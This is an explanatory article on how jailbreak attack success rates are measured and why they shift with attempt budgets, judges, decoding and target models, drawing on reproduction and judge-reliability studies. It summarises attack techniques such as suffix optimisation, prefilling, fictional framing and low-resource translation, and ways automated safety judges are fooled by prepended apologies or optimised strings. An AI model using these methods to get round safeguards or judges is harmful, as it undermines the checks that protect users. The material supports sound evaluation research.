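# Why measured jailbreak robustness changes between evaluation setups

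## What does an attack success rate measure?

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. To test a jailbreak, researchers try it on a list of harmful requests and calculate the percentage on which it succeeds, called the attack success rate (ASR). Most quantitative claims about jailbreaks rely on the ASR, including claims that one attack beats another or that a defence has made a model safer.

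*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) traces the attack success rate to work on neural networks that predates jailbreaking, in which researchers counted how often a small, deliberate distortion of the input caused an error. Counting is harder with language models because researchers have to decide what a harmful answer looks like, how many attempts the attacker gets and how to sample the model's output. Two research groups seldom make all of these choices in the same way.

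### One request through a test

A test set might contain a request for help writing a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving away a password. The attack success rate is a percentage of requests like this one. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that most test sets hold only 100 to 500 requests, and that some papers use as few as 40.

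The tester usually puts the request into an attack template, which is reusable wording, such as a fictional scene, that can hold any request. Some attacks use a search to find the wording instead. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack from 2023, appends a string of characters to the request and adjusts the string over hundreds of steps until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

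Software then places the wrapped request inside a chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that mark the system, user and assistant turns in the model's input. The system turn carries the model operator's standing instructions, and some testers leave it out. A prefilling attack writes the start of the model's answer into the assistant turn. The model generates each new word from all the text before it, so it continues from an opening that appears to comply.

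The assembled text goes to the target model, the model under attack. A defence may work inside this model. Activation steering, for example, changes the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute and pass on) while it runs, such as by adding a vector associated with refusal. As a defence, it is meant to make the model refuse more often without retraining.

At each position in its answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same input should give the same response each time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. Beyer and colleagues point out that robustness research mostly uses greedy decoding while chat products use sampling, so a typical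 test examines one of the many responses users might get.

The response ends when the model stops or reaches a length limit. A procedure called the judge then labels it as a successful attack or not. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier or a second language model with written instructions. The simplest kind, a keyword judge, searches the response for listed phrases, usually refusals, and counts it as a success if it finds none. Maple and colleagues found three meanings of success in the literature: the model does not explicitly refuse, it makes a real attempt to respond, or it fulfils the harmful purpose of the request. A general lecture on email fraud would count as a success only under the first meaning. A clumsy half-draft of the phishing email would also count under the second, and only a usable email would count under all three.

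Finally, the counting rule turns the labels into a percentage. It includes the attempt budget, which is the number of responses an attack may draw for one request before the request counts as a failure. The evaluation setup consists of the requests, attack settings, templates, target model, decoding, software, judge and counting rule. Evaluation drift occurs when a change in this setup moves the measured rate but the safety of the system stays the same.

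Several groups have published shared test sets to keep parts of the setup the same across studies. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, and used ASR as its main metric. HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) provides a common framework for comparing automated attacks and a classifier for scoring responses. JailbreakBench (Chao et al., 2024) fixes the requests, the attacker's assumed access and the evaluation settings, and publishes the attack prompts. StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) grades how specific and convincing a response is, because a response that isn't a refusal can still be useless to a criminal. Each benchmark made results obtained with it easier to compare, but comparing results across benchmarks remains difficult because they use different requests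 and scoring methods.

### From labels to a percentage

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the common formula. Take n requests, and call the i-th request qᵢ. The target model's response to it on attempt t is yᵢₜ. The judge J returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The tester makes Kᵢ attempts on request i, where Kᵢ is at most the attempt budget K and may be smaller if the attack stops at its first success. Then:

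bᵢ = the largest of J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) over the attempts t = 1, …, Kᵢ

ASR = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

A request counts as broken (bᵢ = 1) if the judge accepts at least one response to it, and the ASR is the fraction of requests that are broken. Because bᵢ is a maximum over responses, it doesn't record how many of them succeeded. A request with one success in a hundred attempts adds as much to the ASR as a request with a hundred successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls the name misleading because the ASR measures the share of the attacker's goals that are achieved, while readers expect the share of attacks that succeed.

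Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, with no attack, and drew 100 responses to each. Under a keyword judge, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, the ASR was 100%. A request counted as a success if at least one of its responses did, so the ASR could reach 100% even if only 50 of the 5,000 responses were successes.

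Some benchmarks do count responses. Maple and colleagues define ASR as the number of violating responses under attack divided by all responses under attack. Their benchmark reuses 264 requests across eleven attacks. If only one of the attacks tried on a request succeeds, that request adds one violating response, and its other responses lower the rate. Under the any-of-K formula, with those attacks as the attempts, the same request would count as a full success for the attacker.

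A similar gap appears within a single attack that has adjustable settings. Papers tend to report the setting that scores highest. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) accepts that this describes an attacker's best single choice, but argues that a defender also needs to know which requests succeed under at least one setting. In both attack families it examined, the best setting failed on some requests that worked under other settings, so a developer who patched against the best setting would have left the model vulnerable to those requests.

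The formula also counts requests that the model would have answered without an attack. Maple and colleagues account for this by sending every request twice, once plainly and once under attack. Across their eight target models, the judge labelled 11.08% of responses to the plain requests unsafe, against 18.65% under attack. They call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap. Taken alone, the 18.65% figure would considerably overstate the attacks' effect.

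### Why two rates differ

Two attack success rates can differ because they measure different quantities, because they measure the same quantity with different error, or because the system's behaviour changed. Only the third explanation supports a claim that robustness improved, so anyone making that claim has to rule out the first two.

The most obvious reason two ASRs can measure different things is that the attacker got a different number of attempts per request. In Nguyen and colleagues' main benchmark, Llama 2 answered each plain request once, and the ASR was 0%. With 100 responses per request, it was 50%. The model and requests were the same, and so was the judge, a Qwen3 language model that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. Both figures are legitimate, since the first describes a user who asks once and gives up, and the second describes one who keeps asking.

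Even when two tests aim to measure the same quantity, their results can differ because each test set is a sample. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack breaks 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its underlying success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two papers could therefore report 45% and 55% for equally strong attacks without either having made a mistake. Testing more requests narrows this interval but doesn't correct the error from a judge that systematically mislabels one kind of response.

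When judges disagree, it can be hard to tell whether they are measuring different things or one of them is wrong. In the experiment with 100 responses per request, the attack success rate was 100% under the keyword judge, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. The keyword judge checks only whether refusal phrases are absent, and it may have done that perfectly. It did badly at detecting useful criminal assistance, and the responses included incoherent text. Nguyen and colleagues rightly do not infer from the disagreement alone that one of the judges is wrong, since whether a label is an error depends on what it was supposed to mean. Their own reading of the responses put the rate at about 42%, close to the Qwen3 figure, but they describe that reading as informal and subjective, so it is weak evidence.

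The rate can also change because behaviour really changes, as when a developer retrains a model or adds a filter. Even then, a lower rate does not necessarily mean a safer system. Three of the large models in the MLCommons benchmark (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues consider that the models may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or produced answers that the judge could not decode. Their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

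Version 0.5 of the benchmark reported a Resilience Gap of 19.8 points, and version 1.0 reported 7.57. The two releases used different models, requests, attacks and judges, and Maple and colleagues warn against taking the fall as direct evidence of safer models. The three models in version 1.0 with 31 billion parameters or fewer had a mean gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result, so much of the apparent progress depends on which models went into the average.

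### When does a comparison hold?

Chouldechova and colleagues turn these distinctions into a test for claims such as "this attack is stronger" or "this system is safer". They start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The claim that the new treatment is better is about patients in general, so it depends on survival rates in the wider population, which the trial's percentages only estimate. Statisticians call the population quantity that a study is meant to estimate the estimand. A trial that compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would not support the claim, however many patients it enrolled.

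For jailbreaks, they argue, the estimand depends on three things that papers often leave vague: an exact criterion for which responses count as undesirable, a population of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The judge stands in for the criterion and the test set for the population. Two ASRs support a comparison if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that comparing the two estimands bear on the claim. The second, measurement validity, requires that each ASR accurately measure its own estimand.

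Using the same procedure for both measurements does not guarantee a fair comparison. The judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's, or a developer may have trained the newer model on the test requests. A fair comparison also doesn't always need the same procedure. For example, testing one system in English and French requires different requests in each language.

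Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is Generation Exploitation, an attack published by Huang and colleagues in 2023 that varies the decoding settings without changing the request. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But the two figures were counted differently. For Generation Exploitation, the testers drew 8 responses under each of 49 decoding settings, 392 in all, then had a scoring model choose the most promising one and passed it to the judge. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of optimisation and then drew one response. So 0.89 is close to the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 is the chance that a single response does. An attack that works on a request once in a hundred attempts would almost certainly work at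 least once in 392.

The original comparison is partly defensible, because each attack ends with one response and GCG's 500 steps are a substantial effort. The figures are relevant to which complete attack succeeds on more requests when run as published. But they provide little evidence about whether changing the decoding settings is a stronger technique than optimising a suffix, because the number of attempts changed along with the technique.

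To separate the two, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the decoding experiment on the same 100 requests, with 49 responses per request at every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of requests where at least one of the 49 responses succeeded rose with temperature. So most of the gain came from drawing many varied responses and keeping the best. The result is less clear on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where the single-response rate also rose with temperature.

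The example supports the first condition, but it shows only that the evidence did not justify the ranking, which could still be correct. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, using the suffixes it produces along the way, but they report no such run, so it is still unknown which attack would have the higher success rate under equal budgets.

They also describe comparable estimands as a necessary condition, which seems too strong. If GCG had scored 0.95 with its single response, it would have beaten 0.89 despite the smaller budget, and more attempts could only have raised its rate. A mismatch in attempts undermines a comparison when it favours the method that scored higher, as it did here. Some purposes don't require a comparison at all, since one harmful response that a person has checked proves that a weakness exists, whatever the rate.

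### Two rates from one set of responses

Consider an invented test with ten requests, labelled A to J, and five responses to each. Assume that the judge makes no mistakes.

| Requests | Successes per request, out of 5 | Successful responses | Broken requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B to F | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| G to J | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten | | 8 of 50 | 6 of 10 |

With five attempts per request, the attack succeeds on six of the ten requests, an ASR of 60%. It succeeds in 8 of the 50 individual responses, or 16%, which is also the best estimate of the success rate for an attacker with only one attempt. The 60% figure suits a service that lets users regenerate answers, while 16% suits one that locks an account after the first harmful request. If one paper reported the 60% as the ASR of an undefended model, and another reported the 16% as the ASR of a model with a new defence, the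 defence would appear to have cut the ASR by 44 percentage points even though it had changed no responses.

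## How closely do reported success rates reproduce?

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reran 30 attacks under the conditions described in each attack's original paper. The new success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. Individual attacks came out as much as 16 points below or 20 points above, and the average gap, ignoring its direction, was 5.7 points.

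### Rebuilding thirty attacks

Fang and colleagues had language models do the programming. A planner (Gemini 3 Pro) read each paper, along with any original code, and wrote a detailed specification. A coder (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) implemented it. An auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) then compared the program with the specification line by line, without running the program, and sent it back if anything was missing or different. The process took 28 minutes per attack on average. The models had both the paper and the original code for 22 attacks, and only the paper for the other eight.

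The researchers then ran each program, copying the original requests, target model and attack parameters as closely as they could. They matched the judge and its scoring instructions only "whenever feasible", so some re-runs may have used a different judge. If a paper reported several results, they picked the one in its main table for the newest GPT model. Some papers left out details such as decoding settings or the number of retries, so Fang and colleagues describe the gaps between reported and reproduced success rates as estimates.

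Some of the 30 attacks are variants of one method, and the researchers count 26 separate implementations after merging the variants.

### Why the average gap is so small

A gap here is the rebuilt attack's rate minus the published rate. Sixteen of the gaps were positive and fourteen were negative, so they largely cancelled out. Five of the attacks illustrate this:

| Attack | What it does with the request | Gap (points) |
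|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | Places it inside layers of fiction | +0.4 |
| ABJ | Presents it as a task of analysis | +4.9 |
| ReNeLLM | Rewrites it and embeds it in a scenario | +13.5 |
| SCP | Has the model write harmless text first | −11.8 |
| ISA | Rephrases it to make the intent look benign | −16.0 |

These five gaps average −1.8 points, but they average 9.3 points in absolute size. They include the two largest shortfalls in the study, so the typical gap is smaller.

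The signed mean helps show whether jailbreak papers exaggerate as a group. If most of them had inflated their results, the rebuilt attacks would have had lower success rates than the published ones on average, and they didn't. The mean size of the gap is a better guide to how far off a single published figure may be. If one paper reports 80% and another 75%, the difference is smaller than the average gap between a published rate and its re-run.

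Some of the average 5.7-point gap could be due to chance. If two teams each tested the same attack on 100 freshly drawn requests, and its true success rate was 80%, their results would differ by about 4.5 points on average even if they did everything identically. Re-using the same requests removes part of this variation. In tests of JailbreakBench, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts the effect of randomness in models queried through an online service at 1 to 3 points at most. Fang and colleagues don't state how many requests they used for each rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the average gap is due to chance. With 100 requests or more, chance would be unlikely to explain gaps of 16 or 20 points.

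### Where the large gaps came from

According to Fang and colleagues, the largest overshoots came from their version of SATA-MLM, an attack that hides a key word of the request and has the model fill it in. Their program retried more persistently and kept the focus on the main hidden word, so fewer attempts ended in an invalid output or an early refusal. This made it a somewhat stronger attack than the original, so the overshoots don't suggest that the published rate was wrong.

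ISA had the largest shortfall, 16 points below the published rate, and an attempt to fix it did not help. The rebuilt program's core logic already matched the original code. Fang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the shortfall comes from details outside that logic, such as how the software formats messages, the default limit on response length, and how text passes between the attack's two rewriting steps. If they are right, a team with both the paper and the code can still miss the published rate because of such details.

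The researchers rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. Having the code raised the mean success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%, while the original papers reported 77.0%. GTA, a complicated attack that plays out a game-theory scenario over several turns, gained the most, at 48.6 points. EquaCode, which mostly fills in a template, gained 5.3. The code included details the papers had left out, such as default values, retry rules and required output formats. But the versions built with code were still 9.3 points above the published mean, almost as far from it as the paper-only versions, which were 10.5 points below. The five attacks were also not a random sample, since the researchers chose some of them for their large positive gaps.

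The result also depends on which model reads the paper. When Fang and colleagues replaced the planner with another model, Kimi K2.5, GTA's rate fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was 94%. The likely reason is that the coder and auditor had instructions to follow the planner's specification and not to read the paper. An auditor with those instructions can confirm that a program matches the specification, but is unlikely to notice if the planner misunderstood the paper.

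The same experiment shows that matching a published rate is weak evidence that a program is faithful. The main version of ReNeLLM scored 72.4%, 13.5 points above the published rate, which must have been about 59%. Fang and colleagues also built five altered versions, replacing the planner, coder or auditor with Kimi K2.5 or removing the planner or auditor. These scored between 54% and 66%. The researchers describe the lower scores as a loss of quality, but all five were closer to the published rate than the main version's score was. A programming mistake that weakens an attack can, by chance, bring its success rate into line with the published one.

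Fang and colleagues therefore also checked some programs directly. The original and rebuilt versions of Past Tense, which rewrites a request as a question about history, had the same outcome on each of three requests. When they compared four other attacks with the original code by hand, the scores ranged from 12 to 16 out of 16. ReNeLLM scored 13, with only minor differences, such as a fixed temperature where the original drew a new one for each call. These results are reassuring about the attacks checked, but the researchers acknowledge in their conference slides that the checks are not exhaustive proof for all 30.

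### Reasons to discount the average

The procedure tried to correct success rates that came out too low, but not those that came out too high, even by 20 points. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, another agent, Claude Code, looked for differences that might explain the shortfall and patched the program. The researchers then ran it again and kept the patch if the rate was at least as high as before.

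Fang and colleagues report results for the six attacks with the largest initial shortfalls. The repair narrowed the gap for five of them, and the mean gap for the six went from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Averaged over all 30 attacks, that improvement adds about 1.7 points to the overall mean. If the overall figure uses the repaired versions, as the published procedure implies, the mean without the repairs would have been about −1.5 points instead of +0.26.

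This is a sensible way to build a library of working attacks, because most programming mistakes make an attack weaker. It is less suitable for measuring reproducibility, because results vary by chance, and keeping the better of two runs raises the expected rate even if the patch does nothing. Still, a mean of −1.5 would also be small, so the repairs don't overturn the finding that published rates show little general inflation.

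The way the software handled technical failures may also have raised some rates. If a call to a language model still failed after several retries, the software left that request out of the calculation. If an attack succeeds on 20 of 50 requests and five others end in technical failures, the success rate is 44% when those five are left out and 40% when they count as unsuccessful. Fang and colleagues gave the coder a good reason for this rule, which is to stop programs from inventing a result when a call fails. But the rule can still create a gap between the reproduced and original rates if the original paper counted failures differently.

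A more serious uncertainty is how the 30 attacks were chosen. Fang and colleagues considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and they don't report how many papers they attempted or whether they dropped any that failed to reproduce. If they had tried ten more attacks, found shortfalls of 30 points on each and left them out, the mean across all 40 would have been −7.3 points. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, but a reader can't rule it out without knowing how many attacks they tried.

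The study also covers a limited range of methods. According to the slides, Fang and colleagues left defences, attacks on images and other media, and attacks that use a model's internal gradients for future work, so the results don't show how well the published rates for GCG or a steering-based defence reproduce. The researchers matched one setting per paper, so an attack could reproduce well on a GPT model and badly on the other models in the same paper. The argument of *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* also applies to re-runs, because one matching figure is little evidence of an attack's results in other settings.

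Given these limits, the lay summary of *Jailbreak Foundry* fairly describes the re-runs as "usually matching" the published rates, if a difference of five or six points counts as a match.

### One test for all thirty attacks

A re-run under matched settings shows whether a published figure was accurate for the system in the paper, but not how the attack performs in other setups. To measure that, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on AdvBench requests against ten target models, with GPT-4o as the only judge. A low rate in this standardised run doesn't mean that an attack failed to reproduce, because the target model, and often the judge or the requests, differed from those in the original paper.

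QueryAttack, which rewrites a request as a structured database query, had a published success rate of 82.2% on AdvBench requests against GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the judge. In the standardised run, it was one of three attacks that disguise the request as code or another formal structure, and the three averaged 2.1% against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. QueryAttack therefore can't have scored much above 6% there. Both the target and the judge had changed since the original test, but the judge is unlikely to explain the fall, because the three attacks averaged 65.2% against GPT-5.1 with the same judge, GPT-4o.

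DeepInception shows the same contrast within a single study. Its success rate was within 0.4 points of the published one under matched settings, but 0% against GPT-5.1 in the standardised run. Other attacks did well on that model. One version of JAIL-CON, which interleaves two tasks, reached 94% on GPT-5.1 and 100% on the open model Qwen3-14B, but 0% on GPT-OSS-120B. EquaCode ranged from 2% on GPT-OSS-120B to 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack, requests and judge stayed the same in each comparison across models, so the target model is by far the most likely cause of the differences.

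Comparisons between attacks on the same target are less reliable. Fang and colleagues kept each attack's published parameters, including its attempt budget, to avoid altering the method, so some attacks had far more resources than others. They found that PAIR, in which a second language model revises the prompt after each failure, and GTA achieved high success rates but used many more tokens per request than ReNeLLM or EquaCode. They call the standardised results "apples-to-apples", which is reasonable for comparing one attack across several models but too strong for ranking attacks.

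Even the ranking of broad strategies depended on the target model. Against GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's responses averaged 71.5%, while those that try many independent variations averaged 45.0%. Against GPT-5.1, the independent variations did better, averaging 50.9% compared with 26.8%. Two papers that each tested only one of these models could have reached opposite conclusions about which strategy works better, even if both reported their rates correctly.

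### Other re-runs

A published attack can stop working even though its text hasn't changed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a 2024 case involving JailbreakBench's published attack prompts. GCG's prompts had succeeded against GPT-3.5 on 44% to 50% of requests, depending on which collection the requests came from. After the prompts became public, GCG's success rate on GPT models fell to about 5%. The thesis gives "safety patches" as the likely cause, but outsiders can't see what a company changes behind an online service. If patches were the cause, the original measurement was accurate and the model became more resistant to those prompts. A new GCG search might still have found others that worked.

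Nguyen and colleagues re-ran eight attacks on three open models, with 50 AdvBench requests per model. They adapted the attacks to the models and computing power they had. For example, their version of GCG ran for 250 optimisation steps, half as many as in the comparison with Generation Exploitation. They state that they did not intend to reproduce the published scores, so a difference between their rates and the published ones is not a failed reproduction.

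Nguyen and colleagues' results show how easily someone could mistake a difference between judges for a failure to reproduce. DeepInception, which Fang and colleagues reproduced almost exactly, had no successes in Nguyen and colleagues' 150 tests according to a trained classifier, 56 according to the Qwen3 judge and 99 according to a keyword judge. PAIR's success rate on Llama 2 was 8% under the Qwen3 judge, 60% under the classifier and 88% under the keyword judge, compared with 0% in the JailbreakBench tests.

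## How much does the choice of judge change the result?

The three judges gave PAIR such different success rates on Llama 2 because they checked for different things. How a judge decides also affects which mistakes it tends to make.

### How each kind of judge decides

A keyword judge looks only for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", so most of its errors are labelling failed attacks as successes (false positives). Gibberish, a change of subject and a refusal in unlisted words all count as successes. The judge can also miss a real success if the model apologises before helping.

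A trained classifier is usually a language model trained further on labelled responses. HarmBench's classifier receives the request and the response, and labels the attack a success if "Yes" is a more likely next word than "No". Nguyen and colleagues used the classifier from the Generation Exploitation study. It was trained on pairs of answers in which people had picked the one they preferred, based on helpfulness and harmlessness. It gives each response a risk score and counts the attack as a success if the score is above 0.5. A classifier's errors depend on how closely the responses in a test resemble its training examples, so the same classifier can flag too much for one attack and too little for another.

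Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, define a prompted judge as one model combined with one prompt, so changing either of them produces a different judge. StrongREJECT's prompt asks whether the response is a refusal (r = 1 if it is, 0 if not), how specific it is (s, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is (c, from 1 to 5). The score is then:

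z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal always scores 0. Nguyen and colleagues counted a response as a success only if it scored above 0.5, so a response rated 3 for both specificity and convincingness fails with a score of exactly 0.5. Raising either rating to 4 gives 0.625, which is a success. The prompt also includes an instruction to give the higher rating when unsure, which makes borderline responses more likely to count as successes. The typical errors of prompted models depend on both the model and the wording of the prompt, but small models with simple yes-or-no prompts tend to miss harmful responses.

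### From judge errors to a wrong rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The detection rate is the share of true successes that it labels as successes. The false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula that connects them to the reported figure:

measured rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

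Suppose 20% of responses are true successes. A lenient judge with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 10% reports a success rate of 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 27%. A strict judge with a detection rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 2% reports 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 11.6%. The lenient judge's figure is more than twice the strict judge's for the same responses.

If a defence cuts the true rate from 20% to 2%, the measured rate falls from 27% to 11.7% under the lenient judge and from 11.6% to 3.0% under the strict one. The tenfold improvement looks roughly twofold with the lenient judge and fourfold with the strict one. The lenient judge understates the improvement more because false positives make up 9.8 of its 11.7 percentage points, and improving the model can't remove them. If one paper tested the undefended model with the strict judge (11.6%) and another tested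 the defended model with the lenient judge (11.7%), the defence would appear to have no effect.

Each judge on its own still shows an improvement. A judge will on average rank two attacks or two defences correctly if its two error rates are the same for both and it is more likely to flag a true success than a failed attempt. The order can reverse when the error rates depend on the attack. Suppose a judge has the lenient error rates on responses to attack A and the strict ones on responses to attack B. If A truly succeeds 20% of the time and B 30%, the measured rates will be 27% for A and 16.4% for B.

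### An attack that scored both 96% and 2.7%

The judges' results differed most on one of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues ran on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3-8B. This attack translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, which are low-resource languages (models' training data contains little text in them), then translates the answers back into English for the judge. Out of 150 combinations of request and model, the keyword judge counted 144 successes (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and the Qwen3 judge, which followed StrongREJECT's criteria, 4 (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight under the keyword judge and the classifier, and last under the Qwen3 judge.

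Much of the gap comes from responses that neither refused nor helped. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna responses that had gone to the classifier, one for each request, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model took translation to be the task. The classifier had labelled 40 of the 50 as successes. Only 19 responses were not translations, so at least 21 of the 40 successes were translations. The review doesn't establish the true success rate for these responses, but it is at most 38%, if all 19 others gave real help, compared with the classifier's 80%.

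For DeepInception, the attack that uses layers of fiction, the classifier found no successes and the Qwen3 judge found 56, so the classifier isn't simply too lenient. It may have failed to recognise harmful content inside a story, or the Qwen3 judge may have given credit for stories with little useful content. For attacks that produce several responses per request, part of the disagreement could also come from how each procedure chose which response to count, but DeepInception produced only one.

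The Qwen3 judge can also be more lenient than the keyword judge. With PAP, an attack that rephrases requests using persuasion techniques, the Qwen3 judge counted all 50 requests as successes on Vicuna, while the keyword judge counted 46 and the classifier counted 9. The keyword judge counted a request if any of its responses lacked a refusal phrase, so on at least four requests every response contained one and the Qwen3 judge still found a success. It may have been right, since a model can help after a disclaimer. However, the same Qwen3 model had written the persuasive prompts, so the judge was not independent of the attack.

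Across all eight attacks, the mean success rates were 68.3% under the keyword judge, 20.0% under the classifier and 26.8% under the Qwen3 judge. The results are strong evidence that the choice of judge can determine which attack ranks first. They provide little evidence about which judge is most accurate, because Nguyen and colleagues did not check any of the three against independent human labels.

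### Four judges against human labels

Measuring a judge's errors requires responses that people have labelled. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 responses from the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. By that standard, about 45% of the responses were harmful.

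Gao compared HarmBench's classifier with three small open models, each given a short prompt to judge whether the response complied with the harmful request. In the table, precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" labels that the human majority agreed with. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Detection rate | Precision | Responses labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
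| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

If the 596 responses had come from a test of one attack, the attack's measured success rate would have ranged from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The classifier caught nearly all the harmful responses but also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. The prompted models were usually right when they flagged a response, but they missed between a third and nearly all of the harmful ones.

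These figures probably understate how well prompted models can perform. All three models were small, Gao ran them in compressed form to fit on a single graphics card, and the prompt was an untuned first version. Larger models might detect far more. The classifier also had the advantage of a dataset designed around it. Gao recommends classifiers over prompted models for scoring attacks, but this comparison is too lopsided to support that as a general rule.

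Gao also tested whether harmless additions could change a judge's label. Gao took responses that each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless text, leaving the harmful part unchanged. Adding one sentence of refusal at the start reversed between 39% and 88% of the prompted models' labels, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. The effect appeared in all three prompted models, though the figures for two of them are rough because they had correctly flagged only 47 and 16 responses. *Know Thy Judge*, a 2025 study of safety judges, similarly reports that minor changes that did not affect a response's safety raised a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points.

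Some models apologise before they answer, so a judge that counts an apology as a refusal can make a defence look more effective than it is. If a defence taught a model to apologise and then comply, the measured attack success rate would fall even though users got the same harmful answers.

The classifier resisted added sentences but was vulnerable to an optimised attack. When Gao used GCG to search for a string of characters that would fool it, the classifier relabelled 21 of 30 harmful responses as harmless. Such strings are unlikely to turn up by accident. The risk is greater when an attack uses a judge's scores to guide its search and researchers then use the same judge for the results they report.

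### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, ICML 2026) makes the much stronger claim that automated judges are, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip when attacks are used. It draws on 6,642 human labels, about eleven times as many as Gao had.

The researchers took 100 HarmBench requests and ran five attacks on four open models. People rated the responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. A response could count as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked, because the ratings measured willingness to comply. The researchers then compared four judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful for each pairing of attack and model, so guessing would score 50%. The judges averaged 57% according to the text of the March preprint, or 53% according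 to a figure caption.

The judges' accuracy depended on the attack, the target model and the topic. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests but on 58% of Gemma-27B's. The judges generally did slightly worse with smaller models' responses. Some requests were also far harder to judge than others. Moving the threshold at which a judge labels a response harmful did not help much. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge, one of the four judges, would score a random harmful response above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance.

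HarmBench's classifier was right on 90% of the responses in Gao's study. Part of the difference from Schwinn and colleagues' result comes from how they chose responses for people to label. To save effort, they had people label only the responses that another judge, StrongREJECT's fine-tuned model, had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to label, and kept responses that look harmful whether or not they are.

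In an invented test of 1,000 responses, StrongREJECT's judge flags 100, and the other 900 are refusals that any judge would recognise. A second judge labels 54 of the 100 correctly, which is close to a coin flip, but it is right on 954 of the 1,000 overall, while a coin would be right on about 500. The "coin flip" result therefore describes the responses that one judge had already flagged, rightly or wrongly, and not a whole jailbreak test.

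The result still matters, because the difficult cases largely determine the success rate. Suppose 50 of the 100 flagged responses are truly harmful, and the second judge flags 45 of those along with 41 of the harmless ones. The measured success rate would be 8.6% when the true rate is 5%, even though the judge labelled 95.4% of all responses correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a judge's value when most responses are easy refusals.

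Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT's judge had rated safe, so the study can't show how many harmful responses the judge missed. It could find that the judge overstates success rates, but not that it understates them.

The size of the inflation depends on a figure that the preprint reports inconsistently. It counts 1,437 responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, the reverse of what those counts imply. The preprint also reports that the number of responses falls as the rating goes from 1 to 5. If that is right, ratings of 3, 4 and 5 can't account for more than 60% of the responses, so only the 22% figure for harmful responses fits. People would then have rejected almost four in five of the labels they checked from StrongREJECT's judge. The ICML abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* repeats the total of 6,642 without a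 breakdown, so it doesn't show which percentage is correct.

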